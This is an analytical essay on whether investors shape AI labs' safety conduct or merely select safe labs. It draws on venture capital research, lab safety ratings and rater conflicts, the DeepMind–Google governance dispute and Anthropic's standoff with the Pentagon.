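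This estimate depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that investors and companies know each other's quality perfectly, which is unlikely when an investor first meets a start-up. It also assumes that the market has settled into the only possible stable matching and that the hidden factors follow a bell-shaped distribution. Finally, it assumes that the other companies in the market affect which investor a company gets, but not how well the company does afterwards. That last assumption is doubtful when the companies compete. If the strong company in the first town took customers from its middling neighbour and lowered the neighbour's chance by 3 points, the investor's true influence would be 2 points instead of 5.

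Researchers have since used the same method with other measures of an investor's quality. Fust (2020), in *Clean Energy Innovation and the Influence of Venture Capitalists’ Social Capital*, applied it to first venture rounds in California between 2001 and 2019. After correcting for sorting, Fust still found that companies did better at raising money and at going public or being sold when their lead investor was well placed in the network of other investors. An investor's contacts therefore seem to help the companies it backs.

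### New flights to old investments

In *The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring* (2016), Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend tested whether investors influence companies, without using a model of the market. The ideal experiment would have assigned venture money at random. As a substitute, they used new direct airline flights as a source of random changes in how much attention investors paid to companies they already owned. A direct flight makes it easier for an investor to visit a company. Because the investor bought its shares before the flight existed, the flight can't have affected its choice of company. If investors only select companies and don't influence them, a new flight should make no difference.

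One of their examples is Anesta, a drug company in Salt Lake City whose investor, Flagship Ventures, was in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The quickest way to travel between them was to change planes in Chicago, until Delta introduced a direct flight from Boston in 1988. The researchers would compare the change in Anesta's patents after 1988 with the change at companies that got no new flight. If Anesta went from four patents a year to six while the others went from four to five, the researchers would attribute only one of Anesta's two extra patents to the flight.

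Salt Lake City might have been booming in 1988, which could have both attracted the airline and led to more inventions. To allow for this, the researchers compared Anesta with local companies such as Systemed, whose New York investor already had a direct flight. They corrected for booms in the investor's city in a similar way.

The study covered 22,986 American start-ups and 3,158 lead investors between 1977 and 2006. New airline routes shortened the round trip between investor and company for 1,131 pairs by an average of 126 minutes. Afterwards the companies produced 3.1% more patents, and each patent received 5.8% more citations from later ones. The chance of going public in a given year rose by about one percentage point. The chance of either going public or selling the company for more than $25 million rose by up to 1.4 points.

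Patents didn't start to rise before the new routes opened, so promising companies probably weren't attracting the flights. Most of the improvement came one to two years after the routes opened. The results also held for routes created by an airline opening a hub or merging with another airline, which start-ups could not have arranged.

The effect came from lead investors, who usually do most of the supervising and advising of a company. Bernstein and colleagues found effects close to zero when a new flight connected a company to one of its other investors. They also tested flights to randomly chosen investors in places such as San Francisco and Boston who had no stake in the company, and again found no effect. These flights should have helped too if the companies had benefited from easier access to a rich city. The effect on patents was about 4.5 times as large at early-stage companies as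 at later ones.

The researchers couldn't observe whether investors made more visits, so they surveyed 2,109 graduates of their own universities who had worked in venture capital. Of the 306 who replied, 83% said a direct flight would make them visit a company more often. This is reasonable support, although respondents may have overstated how attentive they are. A more serious weakness is that the effect on whether companies went public narrowly lost statistical significance when the researchers controlled for booms in particular industries within each city, though the size of the estimate changed little.

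This is strong evidence against the view that venture investors only pick winners. But it doesn't show how much of the gap between good and bad investors comes from influence, because it measures the effect of slightly more attention from the same investor, while Sørensen's estimate compares different investors. A start-up might gain little from a few more visits and still have turned out very differently with someone else on its board.

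### How investors and founders choose

Studies of how investors select companies can usually only use data on the deals that investors made. Jang and Kaplan (2025), in *Venture Capital Start-up Selection*, also had data on the deals that one firm turned down. The firm, an early-stage investor in Chicago, considered 8,815 deals between August 2015 and December 2021, analysed 366 closely and invested in 114.

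About 10% of all the companies the firm considered went on to raise at least $10 million in venture capital, compared with 15% of those it analysed and rejected and 32% of those it backed. The firm was evidently either choosing better companies or helping the ones it chose. Jang and Kaplan think selection is the likelier explanation, because the firm called itself a passive investor at first, rarely took board seats and did not try to help run companies. Many of the companies it rejected also found money elsewhere.

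However, the firm did expect to help its companies raise their next rounds, and the study mainly measures success by money raised in later rounds. Some of the difference between 32% and 15% could therefore be due to the firm's influence. The study also follows only one firm, which invested small sums in software, health and finance companies in the American Midwest.

The firm, a growth-focused investor, scored companies on the team, the market, the product and the prospects for a later sale or funding round. The team score covered the founders' skills, experience and passion for the business. None of the four scores covered the harm a product might do. This fits the earlier suggestion that venture firms mostly fail to notice cautious founders rather than reject them. However, this was a small fund investing in health software, so it had less reason to ask about catastrophic risks than an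 investor in a frontier lab.

Investors also choose less well than they think. The Chicago firm's team scores predicted whether a company would raise $1 million but not whether it would raise $10 million. Its product and market scores predicted that better. Lyonnet and Stern (2025), in *Machine Learning About Venture Capital Choices*, found a similar mistake in France. They trained a model to predict which companies would succeed and compared its predictions with investors' choices. Venture firms backed some predictably poor companies and passed over some predictably good ones. The firms favoured men, graduates of elite schools and founders in Paris. These founders did succeed more often, but investors exaggerated how much those features mattered.

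Jang and Kaplan object that the French study doesn't identify which companies the investors actually considered, so some of the good companies may never have asked for money. Both studies still suggest that investors rely too much on impressive founders. A safety-motivated investor could make a similar mistake by judging founders on their friends or how fluently they talk about AI risk. Investors would then select founders who resemble careful people, but whose labs might be only slightly more careful than the rest.

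Past success also brings investors better opportunities. Nanda, Samila and Sorenson (2018), in *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success*, found that each additional company that went public among an investment firm's first ten investments was associated with an up to 8% higher rate of going public among its later investments, although the advantage faded over time. Early success makes founders more willing to accept a firm's money, so a firm that was lucky at the start can end up investing in better companies and building a record that looks like skill.

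*How Venture Capitalists and Startups Bet on Each Other* (Ebrahimian and Zhang, 2023) reports an experiment on which investors founders prefer. About 400 American founders seeking venture capital rated more than 8,000 computer-generated investor profiles. The researchers used these ratings to recommend real investors to the founders, which gave the founders a reason to answer honestly. The founders preferred people who had started companies themselves or had long experience of investing, and funds that were large and had done well. About 70 investors rated more than 1,200 invented start-ups in the same way.

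Founders of ordinary start-ups therefore often choose their investors, usually for their skill and connections. The economist David Hsu found in 2004 that founders would accept a lower price for their shares to get an investor with a good reputation. Anthropic's founders may likewise have accepted a lower price to get sympathetic investors. But the traits that mattered in the experiment were related to experience, size and returns, so it provides little evidence of how much lower a price founders would accept from an investor who shared their values.

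Ebrahimian and Zhang used the ratings to estimate how founders and investors divide the value they create together. The investor got 65% of the value with the least attractive type of start-up and 35% with the most attractive type. They also estimated that doubling the number of venture investors would make the average start-up's position worth 50% more and an individual investor's worth 30% less. Founders whom many investors want can keep more of the company and presumably more control over it.

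This creates a problem for research on contracts. If start-ups whose investors have strong control rights do worse than others, the rights may have hurt them, or weak start-ups may have had to grant strong rights because nobody else would fund them. Ewens, Gorbenko and Korteweg tried to separate these explanations in *Venture Capital Contracts* (2019), using a large set of first financing rounds. In their model, founders and investors search for each other over time and bargain over terms when they meet. Sørensen's model doesn't include this bargaining.

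Ewens and colleagues found that a particular split of shares between founders and investors gives a company its best chance of success, but that investors use their bargaining power to get terms more favorable to themselves. Founders still gain from a better investor, because the investor adds more value than it takes through harsher terms. Making it easier for the two sides to find each other would help investors and hurt founders. The paper concludes that studies of contracts must account for selection.

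An investor can influence a company through the terms of their contract, even if the investor never visits or gives advice. But those terms also reflect each side's bargaining power when they signed. Anthropic's investors have little voting power partly because demand for its shares was high, so their weak rights can't be treated as an independent cause of the company's conduct.

### Investors with social aims

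All these studies concern investors who, like the founders, want a company to succeed. Research on responsible investment funds is more relevant to AI labs, because these funds say they want companies to pollute less or treat workers better, and managers may disagree.

Heath, Macciocchi, Michaely and colleagues (2023), in *Does Socially Responsible Investing Change Firm Behavior?*, asked whether socially responsible funds improve companies or choose ones that already behave well. The companies in the funds' portfolios polluted less, had safer workplaces and more diverse boards, and had more satisfied employees. But the funds' ownership did not significantly improve the companies' conduct. The researchers tested this using an outside event that sent more money into responsible funds, which raised the funds' holdings for reasons unrelated to the companies' own plans.

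This is almost entirely selection, with the funds choosing companies that are already cleaner. People who buy these funds do get shares in cleaner companies, so it isn't fraud, but a saver who hopes to make companies cleaner gets very little for the money. The funds may have had no influence because they seldom tried to exert it. They made little use of shareholder proposals, the resolutions that investors can put to a vote at a company's annual meeting.

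In *Active Ownership*, Dimson, Karakaş and Li (2015) used a large asset manager's own records to study its 2,152 attempts to persuade 613 American public companies to change their environmental, social or governance practices between 1999 and 2009. The manager succeeded in 18% of these attempts. In the year after it first made contact, the shares of companies where it succeeded beat those of similar-sized companies by about 7%. There was no such gain where it failed. Success was more likely when the company had a reputation to protect and could afford to change, and when several investors worked together on environmental and social issues.

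The companies might have changed anyway, because the manager chose whom to approach and may have picked companies that were already planning to do what it wanted. A company that had already decided to publish its emissions, for example, could still be counted as having met the manager's request. The study has no random event, such as a new airline route, to rule this out. The 18% is the share of requests that companies met, and the share that changed what a company did may be smaller.

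The two studies are consistent. Most responsible funds in the first study seldom asked companies for anything, and companies ignored them. The manager in the second made more than two thousand requests, and a minority of them succeeded. An investor apparently has to do more than own shares to influence a company.

Investors who dislike a company's conduct can also sell their shares, which supporters of selling say lowers the share price and makes it more expensive for the company to raise money. In *The Impact of Impact Investing*, Berk and van Binsbergen (2021) calculated the likely size of this effect and concluded that it was too small to change companies' decisions much. When a responsible investor sells, someone who doesn't mind the company's conduct buys, and needs only a slightly better return to hold a few more of the shares. They concluded that investors should keep their shares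 and use their votes.

Hartzmark and Shue (2023), in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, found that heavily polluting companies polluted more when their financing became more costly. A company that is short of cash may put off buying cleaner equipment. When financing became cheaper for companies that were already clean, their pollution fell only slightly, because they had little left to cut. These findings are an argument against investing only in companies one already approves of. The argument would apply to AI if careless labs became more careless when careful investors stayed away.

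Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022), in *Exit versus Voice*, made the theoretical case for voting. Suppose a company can spend $10 million to prevent $30 million of harm to other people. The spending would cost a shareholder who owns one part in 100,000 of the company $100. If she gave other people's gains even a hundred-thousandth of the weight she gives her own, the net benefit of $20 million would be worth $200 to her, and she would vote for it. A majority of shareholders who are only slightly altruistic can therefore vote to make a company prevent harm. Selling shares works only if people care much more, because each seller gives up a good investment and changes little alone. But if most shareholders are entirely selfish, they will win every vote, and selling becomes the better strategy.

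The argument for voting doesn't apply to Anthropic's ordinary shareholders, because the founders can outvote them. Selling Anthropic's listed shares would also have little effect as long as others are ready to buy them. Refusing to buy new shares from a private lab can have a large effect if no other investor steps in, because the money would have gone to the lab rather than to another shareholder. OpenAI, for example, found no donor to replace Musk.

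### What carries over to AI labs

Sørensen's result measures the effect of good help by comparing experienced investors with less experienced ones, nearly all of whom hoped their companies would go public. It does not show that investors account for a third of the difference in labs' safety conduct. An investor who wants a lab to delay a profitable model is asking for something its founders may not want, and skill at helping companies grow is no guide to whether they will agree.

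The finding about lead investors probably applies to labs. If investors who stay in the background have almost no effect on patents, which everyone at the company wants, they probably don't have much effect on safety testing either. But the Dimson study suggests that Tallinn, even without a seat on Anthropic's board, could have succeeded with specific requests, such as the director he wanted. The larger effects at early-stage companies suggest that his chances were best in Anthropic's first years.

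Frontier labs are also unusually attractive to investors. Going by Ebrahimian and Zhang's estimates, founders with this much choice should give away less than ordinary founders do, and most of an investor's usual ways of applying pressure depend on what the founders gave away. This is a reason to expect investors to have less influence at Anthropic than at a typical start-up. The reasoning applies less well to DeepMind in 2010, which had few investors to choose from, and to any lab that needs more money than even eager investors will supply.

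The small number of labs makes this hard to check. Suppose there were five labs with safety-focused investors and five others, and that scores within each group typically varied by 10 points around the average. The standard error of the difference between the two averages would be 10 × √(1/5 + 1/5), or about 6.3 points. If investors raised scores by 8 points, that effect would be barely larger than the standard error, even if investors had been assigned at random. With 500 labs in each group, the standard error would be about 0.6 points, and the same effect would be easy to detect.

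Sørensen's method is also harder to apply to AI labs because they compete so directly. A strong rival can both attract the investor a lab wanted and push the lab to release its next model sooner. If the lab then tests that model less, the method will wrongly attribute this to the lab's second-choice investor instead of the rival.

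## Whether safety records differ by type of investor

There are too few AI labs to estimate investors' effects the way economists do for start-ups, but a simpler first step is to compare the labs' safety records. Several groups have scored them, and labs backed by safety-focused investors score better, though not consistently.

### Three sets of scores

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies. The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best, deciding for themselves which indicators mattered most. The institute converted the letters into numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and averaged them.

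In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored only the safety frameworks of twelve companies. In these documents, a company explains how it will look for dangerous abilities in its models and what it will do if it finds them. The researchers work for SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave more credit for a firm promise than for a phrase like "may consider". The median score was 18%.

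Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked whether 16 companies had kept eight promises they made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. They split the promises into 30 yes-or-no items and gave a point for each item that a company's own publications up to the end of 2024 showed it had met. The average score was 53%.

| Lab | Early backers | Present owners or large backers | Safety Index (out of 4.3) | Safety framework | White House promises |
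|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tallinn, Moskovitz, Schmidt and others | Amazon, Google, public shareholders | 2.66 | 34% | 80.0% |
| OpenAI | Musk and other donors | Microsoft, SoftBank, OpenAI Foundation | 2.28 | 33% | 83.3% |
| Google DeepMind | Founders Fund, Musk, Tallinn | Google | 2.01 | 20% | 76.7% (all of Google) |
| Meta | Meta's own business | Public shareholders, with Zuckerberg in control | 1.32 | 21% | 66.7% |
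| xAI | Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia and others | SpaceX | 0.65 | 16% | Did not sign |
| Mistral AI | Lightspeed, Schmidt, Bpifrance and others | Andreessen Horowitz, ASML, Samsung | 0.33 | None published | Did not sign |

The other three companies in the Index are Chinese: Z.ai scored 0.88, Alibaba Cloud 0.87 and DeepSeek 0.47.

### Where the pattern holds and where it breaks

Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the usual examples of labs with early funding from safety-motivated investors, average 2.34 on the Index, compared with 0.97 for the other seven companies. DeepMind could also be placed in the second group, since Thiel was its largest outside shareholder. The gap remains in that case, with Anthropic at 2.66 and the other eight companies averaging 1.10. xAI and Mistral, which both raised their early money largely from venture firms, received failing grades.

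OpenAI does not fit this pattern well. Growth-focused investors have supplied most of its money, yet it scored higher than DeepMind and only 0.38 below Anthropic. Its safety framework scored one percentage point lower than Anthropic's. It kept 25 of the 30 White House items and Anthropic kept 24, but that difference is too small to mean anything because the two scorers in Wang and colleagues' study initially disagreed on about a quarter of all decisions. On existential safety, which covers the risk that most worries investors like Tallinn, both labs got a D+ for their plans to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

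OpenAI and Anthropic seem likelier to score alike because of their shared origins than because of their investors. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so the two labs began with some of the same people and ideas about testing. Counting OpenAI as safety-backed would preserve the pattern, since Musk, Tallinn and Open Philanthropy all gave it money. But those gifts were tiny next to Microsoft's $13 billion, so they would have needed a remarkably lasting effect to explain OpenAI's score.

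Google has owned DeepMind since 2014, and the lab ranks third, so corporate ownership doesn't necessarily put a lab at the bottom. Meta also funds its AI work largely from its own business, but it scored 0.69 lower than DeepMind on the Index, so a wealthy parent company doesn't guarantee a good score. DeepMind's founders worried about safety early, which may explain its lead over Meta. In the framework scores, however, Meta is one point ahead. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework describes threats and monitoring in more detail, while DeepMind's relies more on discretionary wording.

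Labs with similar backers can also score very differently. OpenAI and xAI have both raised billions from investors who want growth, but OpenAI scored 2.28 and xAI 0.65. Andreessen Horowitz backed both xAI and Mistral, and both got failing grades. It would be rash to blame the firm, because the people who run each lab could explain its low score. Musk has run xAI from the start, and the Index's reviewers thought Mistral's leaders consistently played down the risks of advanced AI.

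A lab's safety score can also change while the same person controls it. Meta rose from sixth to fourth between December 2025 and July 2026, with Zuckerberg in charge throughout. The reviewers credited Meta with a more detailed safety framework and with beginning to engage with the risks of advanced AI.

In the White House study, a company's membership in an industry association predicts its score better than its investors do. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, which is for companies building the most advanced models, averaged 74.4%, and the ten other companies averaged 40.7%. Anthropic scored less than seven points above the average of the other five members, a difference of two items. Size alone can't explain the members' lead, because Apple came last with 13.3%. Companies at the frontier probably face more questions about risk and have more to report, whoever funds them. The association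 has also published guidance on meeting commitments of this kind.

### Investors with stakes in several labs

Labs are harder to sort by their current backers than by their first ones, because the current backers overlap. Google owns DeepMind and 13.4% of Anthropic, and Microsoft owns 27% of OpenAI and holds Anthropic stock. The three highest-scoring labs are therefore linked through these two companies. If either company pressed for more testing at both labs it backs, comparing those two labs would not reveal the pressure.

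Scores also vary widely among labs backed by the same individual. Schmidt backed both Anthropic, the highest-rated company in the Index, and Mistral, the lowest-rated. The three labs that Musk funded or founded scored between 0.65 and 2.28.

Owning stakes in two rival labs could in theory make an investor less keen on a race between them. But if $100 of profit moved from Anthropic to DeepMind, Google would lose only about $13 through its Anthropic shares, for a net gain of about $87. At its present stake, Google therefore still has most of the usual financial incentive to want DeepMind to win.

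### Published policies and actual practice

A lab can raise its scores by publishing more, even without becoming more careful. Stelling and colleagues scored only what the frameworks promise, and they acknowledge that this may overrate labs that don't follow through and underrate labs that do more than they disclose. They cite xAI, which promised in its framework to share test results but released Grok 4 without a report on its testing.

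The Future of Life Institute used a wider range of evidence, including news reports and a survey of the companies, but it too had to take official statements as true. It says it often can't tell whether a lab does little on safety or just discloses little. In the July edition, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh after not returning the survey for the first time. Missing information may explain some of that fall, but not all of it, because the reviewers also criticised xAI over reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of minors.

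The institute rated the quality of companies' whistleblowing policies out of 10, and Anthropic (5.7), Google (5.6), OpenAI (5.4) and Meta (4.7) scored fairly close together. But the reviewers found that the way OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta had treated employees who spoke up did not match their policies. Meta, for example, had enforced an agreement that barred someone from criticising it.

The current harms domain, where reviewers considered models' safety benchmark results, reported incidents and military use, depends least on the documents labs publish. Anthropic still came first, with a B-, and xAI and Mistral still got Fs. The order of the labs in between changed a good deal, and two Chinese labs with no published safety framework, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, did better than Meta. Differences in how much labs publish therefore don't fully explain the gap between Anthropic and the lowest-rated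 labs.

Another rating tests the models a lab has built rather than its policies. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, including when users try common tricks to get round the refusals. But a model's results do not show whether its developer would delay a release or stop training a dangerous successor, which are the decisions investors might be expected to affect most.

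The Safety Index also poses a problem for anyone studying investors because it counts a possible cause of safety conduct as part of the conduct. One of its governance indicators is whether a company's legal structure lets it put safety ahead of profit, and the evidence for Anthropic includes the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which limits investors' power. Removing the whole governance domain gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Based on the published letter grades, which are rounded, Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.45 points with governance included and by 0.34 without it. The ranking stays the same, but about a quarter of Anthropic's lead comes from governance.

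### Who pays the raters

Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which ranks Anthropic, a company he invested in. This conflict of interest kept him off Anthropic's board.

The Future of Life Institute responds that seven reviewers award the grades, not the institute itself. It says it chose them for their expertise and "absence of conflicts of interest", and according to its summary, they volunteered. But the institute also chooses the indicators and assembles the evidence. Companies can earn credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

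One reviewer, Robert Trager, has an indirect financial link to Tallinn. Trager joined the panel for the July edition and holds a post at the Centre for the Governance of AI. The grant list of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Tallinn and others, shows that Tallinn gave the centre $552,000 for general support in 2026, with a further $274,000 marked separately. Nothing suggests that the grant affected Trager's grades, and one reviewer could hardly have decided the result. If all seven reviewers had graded every domain, one would have had to raise each of Anthropic's grades by 2.7 points to create its 0.38-point lead over OpenAI. With only four reviewers per domain, the required increase would have been 1.5 points. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check for smaller effects.

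The reviewers' shared outlook could influence the grades more than money could, because averaging seven grades doesn't remove a leaning that all seven reviewers have. Several of them have spent years warning about advanced AI and were unlikely to view Mistral's leaders favorably. Someone who thinks openness makes AI safer would give Mistral more credit for publishing its model weights, which the institute itself describes in its evidence sheets as giving outside researchers "de facto deep access".

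However, the reviewers gave Anthropic a C+ and criticised its military work. One wrote that its retreat from a promise to pause had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". These criticisms are hard to reconcile with the idea that the institute set out to make Tallinn's investment look good.

SaferAI has conflicts of interest too. It helped write the framework of G42, which then came third of twelve companies in its ratings. Stelling and colleagues disclose this beside the score, and they published their reasons for all 780 individual scores so that readers can check them. According to a grant page on Manifund, a funding platform, SaferAI can't publish a full list of its funders, but has said that they include several institutions and individuals from the wider AI safety field and that it may give more details privately. Tallinn and Moskovitz, two of that field's largest donors, both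 invested in Anthropic. Either might also fund SaferAI, but the public record doesn't show whether either does.

The ratings also overlap, because the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its safety frameworks domain. Anthropic's first place in both is therefore weaker evidence than two independent findings would be. The White House study is a more independent check. Researchers from Brown, Harvard and Stanford used only what companies had published, and ranked Anthropic second. Raters' ties to Tallinn are therefore unlikely to be the main reason Anthropic scores well, although they could have helped it where its scores were close to OpenAI's.

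### How much nine labs can show

Suppose that investors have nothing to do with safety scores and every ranking is equally likely. The Index covered eight companies in December 2025, according to *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025). If two of the eight are safety-backed, they could occupy any of 8 × 7 ÷ 2 = 28 pairs of places, so they would rank first and second by chance 3.6% of the time. With the nine companies in the July 2026 edition, there are 36 pairs and the chance falls to 2.8%.

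That would be fairly good evidence of a gap if Anthropic and DeepMind had come first and second, but OpenAI came between them. Two of the 36 pairs are at least as good as first and third, so the chance doubles to 5.6%. The result also depends on which labs count as safety-backed:

| Labs counted as safety-backed | Places in July 2026 | Chance of doing at least as well |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1st | 1 in 9 (11.1%) |
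| Anthropic and Google DeepMind | 1st and 3rd | 2 in 36 (5.6%) |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | 1st and 2nd | 1 in 36 (2.8%) |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 1st, 2nd and 3rd | 1 in 84 (1.2%) |

Each of these groupings is defensible, and anyone who chooses one after seeing the ranking can make the evidence look weak or strong. Researchers who want an honest test should decide how to classify the labs before the next edition comes out.

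The choice of comparison labs matters just as much. The three Chinese companies work under different laws and disclosure customs, which may lower their scores for reasons unrelated to investors. Without them, Anthropic and DeepMind rank first and third of six, and two labs ranked at random would do at least that well in 2 of 15 cases, or 13%. Anthropic also led the previous edition of the Index, but earlier editions add little evidence. They covered many of the same companies, with similar indicators and mostly the same reviewers, so a lab that did well in December was likely to have done well in July.

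Studying more labs would make it clearer whether safety records differ by type of investor, but not how much of any difference comes from investors influencing labs and how much from investors choosing labs that already share their views.

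## What happened when owners or investors and lab leaders disagreed

Disputes between a lab's leaders and its investors can help separate influence from selection, because the lab can't satisfy both sides and outsiders can sometimes see which one got its way. When leaders and investors want the same thing, both explanations predict that the lab will do it.

Suppose that every possible decision has a place on a scale from 0 to 10, with 10 the most cautious. The leaders want L and the investors want I. The investors' weight, w, is 0 if the lab ignores them and 1 if they always get their way. The lab's conduct, C, is then:

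C = (1 − w)L + wI

If the investors and leaders both want 7, the lab chooses 7 whatever the investors' weight, w, so we can't infer w from its decision. If the leaders want 8, the investors want 3 and the lab chooses 6, then w is (8 − 6) ÷ (8 − 3), or 0.4.

But outsiders rarely know what the leaders really want. Leaders who want 8 may propose 6 because they expect the investors to refuse anything higher. If the lab then chooses 6, the investors seem to have had no weight, even though they moved the lab by two points. Leaders may also ask for 10 in the hope of getting 8. If the lab then chooses 8, they have what they wanted but seem to have lost.

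Public disputes are also an unrepresentative sample. A side that expects to lose will often give way before anyone outside the company hears about the disagreement, so those that become public tend to be ones in which each side thought it could win or cared too much to yield.

DeepMind's founders spent years trying to limit Google's control over their lab. Anthropic refused a demand from the US military while some of its investors were urging it to ease the conflict. These two disputes are more useful evidence than OpenAI's crisis of November 2023, which is harder to interpret because the staff and the largest investor both wanted Altman back.

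### DeepMind's attempts to limit Google's control

DeepMind's founders negotiated for a safety board when they sold the lab to Google in 2014. They wanted outsiders to help oversee what Google did with their technology, and asked Google to keep it out of military use.

According to Mallaby, the board met only once, in August 2015, and the meeting achieved nothing. Elon Musk and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman attended, and by December both were backing OpenAI, a new rival to DeepMind. People who know enough about AI to supervise a lab often have their own plans for the technology. Google had little reason to keep confiding in a board whose members might compete with it.

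The founders then sought a board with real power. Google had reorganised itself in 2015 under a new parent company, Alphabet, and the plan was for DeepMind to have a board of three members from the lab, three from Alphabet and three independents. Alphabet and DeepMind would each have needed two of the independents to reach a majority of five, so Google could no longer have simply given orders. Much still depended on who picked the independents, because Alphabet would have had a majority if it had chosen two who sided with it.

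In 2016 the plan got as far as a term sheet, a summary of a deal's main terms that normally comes before a binding contract. Google later reversed its position.

DeepMind's leaders also planned to raise $5 billion from outside investors, and Hoffman pledged $1 billion. Google owned all of DeepMind, so outsiders could not buy it without Google's consent. But the founders could leave and try to take their colleagues with them, and $5 billion would have paid for a new lab. The plan therefore made a threat to leave more believable, much as Microsoft's job offers later did for OpenAI's staff.

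It was still a weak threat, because AI research was expensive and most of the $5 billion was not yet pledged. DeepMind's accounts show that it lost about £477 million (roughly $600 million) in 2019, even though other Alphabet companies were paying for its services. At that rate, Hoffman's $1 billion would have lasted about 20 months and the full $5 billion about eight years. The money would have run out far sooner as the cost of training leading models rose.

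The talks failed, and the founders did not break away. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks the month before. Two years later, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined lab.

Google, the owner, got what it wanted on who should control DeepMind, so w was close to 1. The founders' preferences helped Google. They seem to have most wanted Google's money and computers with an independent board, but to have preferred having them without such a board to being independent without Google. If so, Google did not have to persuade them of anything, because they would stay even if it refused.

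They also asked for most of these protections too late. They had the most bargaining power before they signed the sale in 2014, because Google still needed their agreement. Google gave up very little by granting them a safety board then, because the board had no votes and nobody outside Google could make it meet again. Microsoft did better at OpenAI by getting its veto written into the contract before it invested its first billion dollars.

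### Lost governance and safety work

The founders did not get the board they wanted for controlling what DeepMind did, but this does not show that the lab became less careful. Its safety research continued throughout the dispute. In 2016 a DeepMind researcher and a colleague at Oxford published a method for interrupting a learning system without teaching it to avoid interruption. The next year the lab released simple simulated worlds for testing whether AI systems behave unsafely. Google DeepMind published its first Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, three years after the talks ended.

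An owner has little reason to stop work of this kind, which is cheap for Google and may improve its products. A safety measure that loses Google customers would be a better test, and the nearest example is a limit on military use. After employees protested against a Pentagon contract in 2018, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. It dropped that promise in February 2025. An independent board might have kept a separate ban for DeepMind, in line with what its founders asked for in 2014.

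However, Hassabis co-wrote the post in which Google explained its new principles. He and his co-author argued that democracies should lead in developing AI, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together. Hassabis may have changed his mind since 2014, or he may have been defending a decision he could not prevent. If he had changed his mind, Google did not overrule him, because he and Google's managers wanted the same thing by then.

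Google may have helped to change Hassabis's mind. He had worked there for eleven years, among people who sold computing to governments, and a founder's views can change a lot in that time without a single argument. In the formula, this kind of influence moves L towards I, so the two sides end up agreeing and the owner's weight can no longer be observed. But Hassabis might have come to the same view at an independent DeepMind. China's progress in AI and Russia's invasion of Ukraine changed many people's opinions about military technology, including outside Google.

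The dispute therefore provides good evidence that an owner can keep control of a lab against its founders' wishes, but much less evidence about how Google affected particular safety decisions at DeepMind. That would require a record of what DeepMind's leaders wanted to do about a particular model and what Google made them do instead, and the governance dispute produced no such record.

### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms

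The Pentagon, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, adopted Claude in 2024. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) bases its timeline on a later court opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept that language. Anthropic refused on the second day.

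Defence officials said that Anthropic's exceptions were unnecessary because both uses were already illegal, according to *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026). If so, the exceptions made little immediate difference to either side, but a limit in a contract would still apply if the law changed or the government began to interpret it differently. The two sides also disagreed about whether a supplier may set limits on the military at all.

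The government did far more than cancel a contract. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the actions President Trump and Hegseth took on 27 February and 3 March included designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security, ordering all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently, and banning defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. On 6 March the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

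OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on 27 February, the day Hegseth's deadline expired, so Anthropic's investors could see that a competitor was ready to take the work. OpenAI also said it was trying to get the designation removed.

### What the investors wanted

The contract was worth about $200 million, or roughly 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* (Mathews, 2026). The ban on contractors was a much greater threat. Anthropic's annualized revenue was then about $19 billion, of which about 80%, or $15 billion, came from business customers. If the designation had driven away customers who accounted for just 5% of that $15 billion, Anthropic would have lost about $760 million a year, nearly four times the value of the contract.

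Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight*, published on 4 March, reports that Amodei discussed the dispute with several large investors and partners, including Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Lightspeed, the venture firm that led Mistral's first round, and Iconiq, another investment firm, also contacted Anthropic's executives. Some investors called people they knew in the Trump administration. The discussions focused on preventing a ban on Anthropic's AI for all Pentagon contractors.

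Investors told Anthropic's executives that they still supported the company and wanted it to find a solution with the Pentagon. Some told Reuters they were frustrated that Amodei had antagonised officials instead of cultivating them, and one person briefed on the matter called it "an ego and diplomacy problem". But some also said that if Amodei appeared to give in, he would alienate consumers who had come to Anthropic because of his stand, as well as a core group of employees. The investors were mainly asking him to change how he conducted the dispute.

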